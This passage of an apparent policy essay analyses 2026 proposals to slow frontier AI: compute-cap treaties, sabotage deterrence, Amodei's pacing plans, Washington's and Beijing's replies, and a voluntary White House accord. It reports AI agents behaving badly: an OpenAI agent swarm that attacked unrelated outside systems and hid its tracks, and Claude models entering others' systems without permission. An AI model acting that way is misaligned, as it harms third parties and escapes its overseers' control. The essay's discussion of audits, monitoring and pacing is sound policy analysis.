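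ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence, set out its plan in *A Narrow Path*, first published in 2024. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the plan prohibits training above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and requires a licence from 10²⁵. It also caps a cluster's speed at 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s, and requires a licence from about 100 H100s.

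The speed limit may matter more than the limit on total operations. A cluster running at the speed limit would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors would have a long time to notice a forbidden run at a site they knew about. They could inspect data centres, look for hidden ones with satellites and aircraft, and keep a register of where chips are. Regulators would approve large runs in advance and could shut down chips with kill switches. But according to the comparison, *A Narrow Path* lacks challenge inspections and whistleblower protection, two of the measures that would help most with the hidden cluster.

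The proposals set very different compute limits. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, an earlier draft by Akash Wasil and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, put its threshold at 10²¹, a millionth of the prohibition line in *A Narrow Path*. A lower limit catches more dangerous projects but also far more harmless ones, and it is harder to enforce because small clusters are easier to hide. Governments would have to agree on a limit before they could start counting chips.

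*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) relies on self-interest to bring China in, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is Max Tegmark's argument about a race nobody wins, and it won't persuade a government that expects to keep control of what it builds.

### Promises between companies

Companies could also agree to pause without waiting for a treaty. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed "coordinated pausing", one of the schemes that Scholefield and colleagues review. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and tell the others, who would pause similar work until everyone had adequate safeguards. The developers could do this voluntarily, sign a contract, or ask a government to require it.

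Two existing OpenAI documents make the company's caution depend on what other developers do, but neither commits it to pause whenever its rivals agree to. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help that rival instead. Its April 2025 safety framework works in the opposite direction by letting the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

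A company that promises to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others accept. The promise could still be valuable, because it would show legislators that the companies objected only to stopping unilaterally. Congress could then bind the American companies with one law, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, and no American company can send inspectors into a Chinese data centre. The promise is unilateral restraint by the American industry unless it also covers Chinese rivals, in which case somebody has to verify that they have stopped, and that requires most of the machinery of a treaty.

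### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, an early critic of the 2023 pause letter, describes a form of deterrence that would not need China's agreement. It is called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals could sabotage the project, for instance by hacking the data centre. The threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying. The three say they are not calling for attacks. They think this kind of deterrence may soon exist anyway and that governments should make it stable.

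MAIM requires no treaty and sets no fixed limit on training. Each government decides, mostly from spying, when a rival's project has become too dangerous. It has no end date and lasts as long as the threat of sabotage is believable. This suits hawks who would never trust China to keep a treaty or let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre. But the threat applies equally to both countries, so a hawk who accepts MAIM has to accept that China may sabotage an American attempt to win. That makes it a poor fit for anyone whose real aim is to reach superintelligence first.

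The MIRI draft also allows sabotage if everything else fails, but both governments know the limit is 10²⁴ operations, and they can ask questions and request an inspection before anyone attacks. Under MAIM, one government may see a project as a bid for domination while the other considers it ordinary business. That makes a mistaken attack more likely, and the victim might not accept that it had done anything to deserve one.

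In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see promise in deterrence. They expect it to slow the most advanced projects for a time but doubt that it would stop AI progress for good. They also worry that better data centre security, which both hawks and safety advocates want for other reasons, could make deterrence more dangerous. If hacking no longer worked, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which could start a war.

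Sabotage doesn't solve the problem of hidden clusters either. A government can't hack or bomb a data centre it hasn't found, and without a treaty it would have no chip register, no right to request an inspection and no protected channel for informers to help it look.

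## The September 2026 call to slow down and Washington's reply

By late summer 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing supported any of the schemes for binding both countries. Then several heads of American AI companies, most of whom had not signed the 2023 pause letter, said publicly that their industry was moving too fast. Within three days, the president and the Speaker of the House both replied that America must not lose its edge to China.

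### Kimi K3, the agent swarm and a resignation

The summer had given both sides new evidence. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 led a coding ranking in July, some Americans concluded that China had caught up, but JPMorgan's analysts said the United States still led in capability. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analysts' view that K3 and another open model, GLM-5.3, "landed close to the US capability frontier" while costing much less to run.

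David Sacks responded to K3 by saying that American rules were the way to "lose the AI race". K3 is weak evidence for that claim, because Congress had passed no rules for frontier models that could have held American developers back. But K3 made the downside of any future delay look larger.

The strongest new evidence for slowing down came from the Hugging Face incident, also in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. The agents organised themselves and hid their tracks, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*. Amodei adds that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, and that some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions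 of dollars in damage, but he doesn't show how he arrived at those figures. He doesn't see the incident as one company's failure, since milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

A hawk could accept all of this and still ask why slowing down is better than improving how agents are confined. But better confinement is a weaker answer to recursive self-improvement, because if AI is speeding up AI development, there is less and less time to work out how to confine agents better.

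In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had already signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, well enough to keep going at full speed.

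On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 172 million views. Coxon also hoped that Chinese researchers would reach the same conclusion, and thought it "should be easy to cooperate" on a mutual slowdown.

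### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later, on 12 September. In January he had thought that slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, which is the China objection almost word for word. Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident changed his mind. Both are about danger and give reason to think that slowing down had become more necessary, but neither makes China more likely to join in.

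He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside experts lasting access of the kind its employees have, down to an office, a badge and a company laptop. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Banks already work with government supervisors inside their offices on similar terms.
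2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this may be illegal without the government's help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China, and find ways to check compliance.

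The first step doesn't slow anyone down by itself. It is meant to make later promises believable, because outsiders in the building could report if a company falsely claimed to be holding back. The China objection applies to the second step, which could put American companies under a speed limit before China had agreed to anything.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had taken enough. He thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. But the difference between pacing and a pause is less clear than he suggests, because a company would have to wait for as long as evaluators kept finding that it needed more time.

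### What slowing down would cost

Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Slowing down normally shrinks a lead, so his claim makes more sense if AI has recently made American developers much faster than they used to be.

The illustrative figures below start from a seven-month lead and cover six months of progress in the two countries. One month of progress means what a developer achieved in a month before AI began to speed up the research. The figures exclude the effects of copying.

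| American speed | American progress in six months | Lead afterwards if China keeps its old speed | Lead afterwards if China also doubles its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the old speed | 12 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| The old speed | 6 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Half the old speed | 3 months | 4 months | China leads by 2 months |
| Stopped | None | 1 month | China leads by 5 months |

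If American developers have sped up and Chinese developers have not, the Americans can return to their old speed and still be seven months ahead, giving up only the further lead they would have gained. If Chinese developers have sped up just as much, the same decision would cut the American lead by six months, as much as a complete halt would have before the acceleration began. Nobody has published good evidence on how much AI is speeding up Chinese research. Kimi K3 suggests that Chinese developers now have models good enough to help, but running large numbers of AI researchers also takes chips, which China lacks.

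### What Amodei wanted from Beijing

As in early 2025, Amodei wanted to widen the gap before relying on it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely. He also wanted action against distillation. In the table's terms, these measures are meant to stop China from doubling its speed.

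Amodei set out several levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on models that improve themselves would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would mean giving up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make everyone much safer. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

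The comparison helps Amodei in one way, because the missile treaties didn't require the two sides to trust each other. But inspectors can count missiles, while there is no agreed unit for measuring the speed of self-improvement. The treaties also left the superpowers roughly equal, whereas Amodei wants to keep China behind, so Beijing would have less reason to sign.

His language may not have helped either. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser complained that China was unlikely to negotiate after such treatment. The letter cites a study that found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public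 more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. Leaders can be less sensitive to such language than the public. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it four years later.

The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he also described himself, in an interview with the network, as having "a hawkish position on China". He was therefore asking other hawks to accept a risk he took as seriously as they did.

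### Support from rival companies

Sam Altman agreed on the day the essay appeared. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, but said his company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

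Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, also agreed. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, counts leaders from Google, where Demis Hassabis runs the DeepMind laboratory, among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Max Tegmark had claimed in 2023 that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but couldn't stop alone. Several were now saying something similar in public, though they asked for less than a pause.

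The only firm commitment in these statements was to give evaluators access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had committed to a specific pace or delayed a specific model. Both were preparing to sell shares, and investors usually pay more for growth. Coordination was supposed to solve this problem by slowing every company at once, but it required the government's help, and the president rejected the idea the next day.

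### Trump's rejection

Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction on 10 September, before the essay appeared. When reporters in Ireland asked him about a slowdown on 13 September, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

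The next morning Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes the post at length. Trump wrote that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing bad things, mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel", and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He then described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it.

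Trump has two reasons besides China for rejecting a slowdown. He says the dangers "won't happen", which would make a slowdown pointless whatever Beijing does, and he casts the people warning about them as conspirators, which lets him dismiss their evidence without answering it. He also boasts of his power over companies and objects to somebody else wanting to decide how to use it, so he isn't arguing that companies should be left alone.

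China's Foreign Ministry publicly attacked the essay on the day of Trump's post, which casts doubt on his claim that China was happy. Beijing may have disliked Amodei's chip controls and still been pleased to see American companies slow down. But Trump was accusing the slowdown's supporters of helping China, and the best known of them wanted tighter limits on China than Trump, who had allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there.

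The mention of data centres suggests another motive. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and voters in both parties were angry about data centres' effects on electricity bills, water and farmland. Trump had kept supporting data centres while other Republicans backed away from them, so the post grouped safety researchers and worried neighbours together as opponents. Democrats saw a political opportunity too. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down", but gave no concrete steps.

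### Sacks tells the companies to go ahead

Sacks had left his job as AI czar in March but still led the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He told the companies that they were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He wrote on X that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

He objected to what the companies wanted from the government. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said they should stop pretending they needed an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. In his view, the threat of lawsuits and pressure from customers already kept them in check. He also questioned the independence of METR, the testing organisation Amodei had named as a possible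 evaluator. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

None of those objections mentions China. Sacks had warned in July that rules would make the United States lose the race, and his September advice that the companies go ahead with a voluntary slowdown is hard to reconcile with that warning. If the main American developers slow down, Chinese developers gain the same number of months on them whether the slowdown is voluntary or required by law.

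He may have reasoned that a company can abandon a voluntary slowdown the day a Chinese rival catches up, while Congress might take months to repeal a law. He may also have expected the companies not to accept his invitation, because fierce competition would keep them from slowing down without a guarantee that their rivals would do the same. In that case the invitation carried no risk for America, but it also didn't help companies that sincerely wanted to slow down.

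Sacks's point about a cartel is a good one. Rivals who agree to limit what they produce can keep prices up and newcomers out, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could do both. Competition law is the usual protection against that. An exemption that covered only safety measures, with officials watching the discussions, would reduce the danger. Altman's remark that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption also supports Sacks, at least for safety work that a company can do by itself. But a shared limit on speed is useful only if the rivals agree to it.

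Liability has backers on the populist right too, including Josh Hawley. The European Union will go further by treating software sold on its own as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. But under both Hawley's proposal and the EU rules, a company might be unable to pay for damage on the scale that Amodei feared.

Sacks's doubts about METR also raise a problem for his own position. If an evaluator the company chooses isn't independent enough, the obvious replacement is a government inspector, but Sacks wanted less government involvement.

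### Johnson's edge and Bessent's race

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was friendlier to safety measures than Trump. On 13 September he said that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", and proposed getting the company leaders into one room. But he wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Asked about regulation on CNN, he warned that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

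Johnson gave his fullest answer two days later, in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said that the companies "can self-regulate" and that "if they want to slow it down, they should", but he said a moratorium was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China". Like Sacks, he treated a slowdown as dangerous only if the government imposed it.

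Amodei also hadn't asked for a moratorium. Johnson may have been answering others who had, including Bernie Sanders, who was in Washington the same day calling for a pause. Johnson was closer to agreeing with Amodei's actual proposals than his headline suggests. He wanted independent auditors and openness from developers, which is much of Amodei's first step. He expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another", which resembles the third. But he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. The two leaders could make promises without one, but they would still need somebody to check that the promises were kept, so Johnson was rejecting one of the more obvious ways to address his own worry about China.

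Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relied most heavily on the argument about China. On 8 September, before the essay appeared, he told an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) adds his warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing won. This is the strongest form of the premise that whoever wins gains decisive power. A week later he said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

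Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms were distilling American closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, and that America needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Open models could win customers who would otherwise choose Kimi K3. But Chinese developers could also download them, and get directly what they now have to extract through distillation. No government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, which makes open models the hardest kind to pace.

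Bessent was also the official most visibly willing to talk to China. On 16 September, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Washington was open to discussing shared dangers with Chinese officials that weekend. Someone who thinks that losing the race would be the end of everything has equally strong reasons to refuse unilateral restraint and to find out whether China would accept limits, so the two positions are consistent.

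### Critics outside the government

The writer Elliot Leavy thought Trump's instincts were right. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sums up the hawks' case. That case is most persuasive if America's lead is already gone, leaving no spare months for safety. Ryan Fedasiuk's July report that China had caught up had given hawks a reason to think so. But the headline fits unilateral restraint better than it fits Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with measures that Chinese officials resented.

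Unlike some others from the security world, Nick Reese, who used to direct policy on emerging technology at the Department of Homeland Security, didn't respond by talking about the race. He suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they have avoided a crash. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said. Airlines compete hard under strict safety rules, so the comparison is a fair challenge to the view that rules and competition can't go together. But it doesn't address hawks' fear of falling behind a foreign rival that follows no such rules.

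In *The Race to What?* (2026), the blogger Stefan Bauschard criticises Amodei from a position between the camps. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But he thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other things irrelevant. These questions are at least as awkward for Bessent as for Amodei, because Bessent said that nothing else would matter.

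Karpf and Sacks distrusted the same companies but drew opposite conclusions about whether the government should regulate them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep its rivals behind it. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be sincere, but did not want the industry to police itself.

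### Beijing's answer and the Global Times

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September, condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for everyone to develop AI openly and for the good of all. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

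Two days later the Global Times published interviews with three Chinese experts. Qi described the quarrel between the companies and the officials as superficial, arguing that both wanted to contain China and keep America's technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American firms had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. He predicted that no company would slow down, since they all "want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, blamed American zero-sum thinking and said that major economies needed to coordinate.

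This is partly right about what the two camps had in common. Amodei did want to deny China chips, and Trump, Johnson and Bessent did want to stay ahead. Many Americans share Ma's suspicion that companies hope to slow everyone but themselves. But a plot to contain China is a poor explanation for Coxon's resignation, the letter from 1,134 employees, or a swarm of agents attacking the wrong targets. None of the three experts discussed that incident or said whether China's developers should take more care. The Global Times is a state newspaper, so its choice of experts probably reflects the message Beijing wanted to send more than what Chinese researchers think.

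These replies give hawks some support, because nobody offered to match an American slowdown, but nobody flatly refused to either. Zhou asked for coordination, and the article criticized American controls and motives, not a speed limit that bound both countries.

### How much of the refusal was about China

If Beijing had offered to accept the same speed limit as the United States, with inspections that worked, Bessent would have lost most of his reason to object. Johnson would have had much less to say against a slowdown, though he would probably still have disliked writing it into law. Sacks would still have had his complaints about a cartel, an approval process and METR, and Trump could still have claimed that the dangers were imaginary and that his critics were conspiring against him. Garekar summarized Trump and his allies as seeing the fears as overblown or self-serving, two objections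 that have nothing to do with China.

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing down, Sacks and Johnson told them to go ahead and do it by themselves. This also suggests that the American lead was not Sacks and Johnson's only concern. Someone who cared only about the lead should have been alarmed by a proposal to give some of it up, and should have urged the companies to keep going.

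The China argument therefore explains the refusal of a moratorium much better than the refusal of milder measures. It was a serious argument against a halt, and nobody in Washington had an answer to the dilemma that Amodei himself had named. Resistance to evaluators, liability or a narrow exemption from competition law had little to do with China and came mostly from distrust of regulators, the companies or the warnings themselves. Johnson was asked about guardrails again on 29 September, hours before he and Trump were due to meet the company leaders at the White House, and Stan (2026) used his answer as a headline, *'I hope it's voluntary'*.

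## Summit, accord and new pause proposals, September to December 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a compulsory slowdown, while Washington and the AI companies argued over a voluntary one. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit on 24 September, which would give the two leaders a chance to agree to a multilateral pause.

### Sanders and the 17 senators

In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) argued on 3 September that a superintelligence that escaped control would be a problem for all of humanity, not just for America or China. Ten days later, Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he wanted world leaders to negotiate a halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. On 20 September, Sanders (2026) appealed to the president's pride in his deal-making and called such a treaty "the deal of the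 century".

Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported that Sanders compared his proposed treaty to the nuclear arms agreement Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s. His treaty would be easier in one way, because neither country has a superintelligence to dismantle. It would be harder in another, because Sanders was asking both governments to give up a technology that either might hope would decide the contest between them. Reagan and Gorbachev gave up one class of missile and kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

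On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An American law can't stop developers in Beijing or Hangzhou, so Sanders still needed the treaty. Speaker Mike Johnson had objected that China would "overlap" the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium, but this objection has little force against a halt that Xi also accepts and that inspectors can check.

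Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, made a more cautious request the same day. Their letter asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using advanced AI, and to consider a mutual pause. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also wanted people to keep meaningful control over military AI and the two governments to discuss technical ways of checking compliance. They wrote that China reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI applications, but they were unsure how consistently it applied those rules.

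The senators wanted Congress and the companies to strengthen American safeguards without waiting for Beijing, but they suggested a mutual pause, which someone who objected only to unilateral restraint could have supported. Mike Rounds had said in 2023 that a pause would need evidence of Chinese compliance, and the senators asked Trump to pursue that evidence. Still, all 17 signatories were Democrats, and a letter led by Democrats six weeks before an election was never likely to attract Republicans.

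Some Democrats also wanted to be tougher on China. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Elizabeth Warren, who had supported a deal with Beijing by signing Van Hollen's letter, appeared beside Schumer at a news conference on the visit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Chip restrictions are compatible with seeking a deal if the threat of losing chips makes Beijing more willing to negotiate, but the two conflict if Beijing takes the restrictions as proof that Washington only wants to hold it back.

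### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American record of the visit is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), the White House announced that the two governments would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and hold their next high-level exchange on the technology's risks and benefits by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks are called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

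CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Because the term replaces "artificial intelligence", the dialogue is about AI in general, not just the technology Sanders wants to ban.

The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose a swarm of agents from an American laboratory broke into Chinese power companies, much as OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. With a working hotline, Washington could explain what had happened and help stop it. How well the channel works will depend on what counts as an incident and whether a government must report incidents that start in its own country. China's one-page statement was "light on details", according to Fortune's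 *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

A hotline doesn't slow any developer down, so it doesn't reduce the United States' lead. Amodei, who calls his position on China hawkish, applauded it in November. The hotline also resembles the early steps in some treaty designs, in which the two governments warn each other of dangers before they accept any limits. The same Fortune article quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability last longer. The two armed forces also planned an agreement on crisis communications.

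Trump and Xi did not agree on a pause, a ban on superintelligence or any other binding limit on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying the meeting brought "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi publicly called for AI to stay "under human control".

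The visit provides little evidence of how China would have answered a pause proposal, because there is no public sign that Trump offered Xi one. Hawks could point to the meagre results as proof that China won't accept limits, but Trump didn't want new limits either. Xi's remark about human control is only weak evidence that China would accept limits, because it committed him to nothing.

### The White House accord

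Trump brought the company leaders to the White House four days after the summit ended. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September, fills one page, with the signatures on another. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

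1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator judges whether the controls are working.
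4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the accord's layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A board committee could decide to stop a training run, but the accord does not set a level of danger at which it must do so. The accord goes beyond published plans to include outside audits, but stops short of prohibition. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

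Incidents at several signatories had already shown why they needed oversight. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) describes the awkward timing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If executives ignore their own staff, the first two layers do little, and the accord depends on an auditor and a board committee willing to overrule those executives.

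Hardly anyone raised the China objection, because the accord barely delayed American companies. David Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Basu quotes Huang as saying at the meeting that trust and innovation were not in conflict.

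Sacks's approval is a little surprising, because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and two weeks earlier he had accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so they could form a cartel. He could fairly reply that agreeing on how to test a model is different from agreeing on how slowly to release it. A voluntary accord is unlikely to develop into an agreement to slow down, partly because companies that set a common pace by themselves would risk violating the competition law that Sacks didn't want to relax.

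### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Republicans had by then lost their Senate majority in the midterms, although Trump could still veto whatever the new Congress passed. In September Amodei had mainly asked companies and governments to coordinate. Now he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles:

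1. Risk assessments. A developer assesses the dangers whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. The government or licensed outsiders test the models and can block both a release and further training inside the company.
3. Embedded evaluators. The law would require companies to admit the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed in September.
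4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The developer has to wait before using a much better model to build the next one.
5. Pacing the frontier. A developer may not train or deploy a model above a given level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The testing rule amounts to licensing, which goes further than Josh Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act.

Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, whereas Trump had spent a year trying to override state laws. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new rules should not protect them from lawsuits. But he rejected Sacks's view that lawsuits and customers were enough to keep companies in check, because he thought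 liability couldn't ensure safety without regulation.

### How the speed limit would work

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, which worries almost nobody. The extreme case is a model that builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and whose successor does the same. He wants a legal line between the two, and proposes a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after producing a significantly more capable model, a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

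During the wait, the developer's staff could continue their research with the help of the previous model, so the setback depends on how much faster research is with the new one. If it is *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the developer back by *W* × (1 − 1/*r*) days of work at the new speed. The table shows illustrative results.

| Waiting period | New model makes research 25% faster | New model doubles the speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
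|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days lost | 7 days lost | 13 days lost |
| 60 days | 12 days lost | 30 days lost | 54 days lost |
| 90 days | 18 days lost | 45 days lost | 81 days lost |

The limit slows research little when a new model is only slightly better than the last one, and most when AI is accelerating its own development, which is how a safety rule should work. It also limits the damage to the American lead, provided that Chinese developers aren't speeding up as quickly. If they are, and China has no waiting period, the damage could be serious. An American company that trained three models a year, each doubling the speed of research, would lose about four and a half months of work under a 90-day wait.

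The rule would be hard to enforce in borderline cases. Someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Inspectors would also have to distinguish capability research from safety research, even though a better method of training a model to follow instructions can serve both. Embedded evaluators would help, since they could see what the staff were using the model for. The strictest version of the speed limit would therefore require giving outsiders a great deal of access.

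### What Anthropic did by itself

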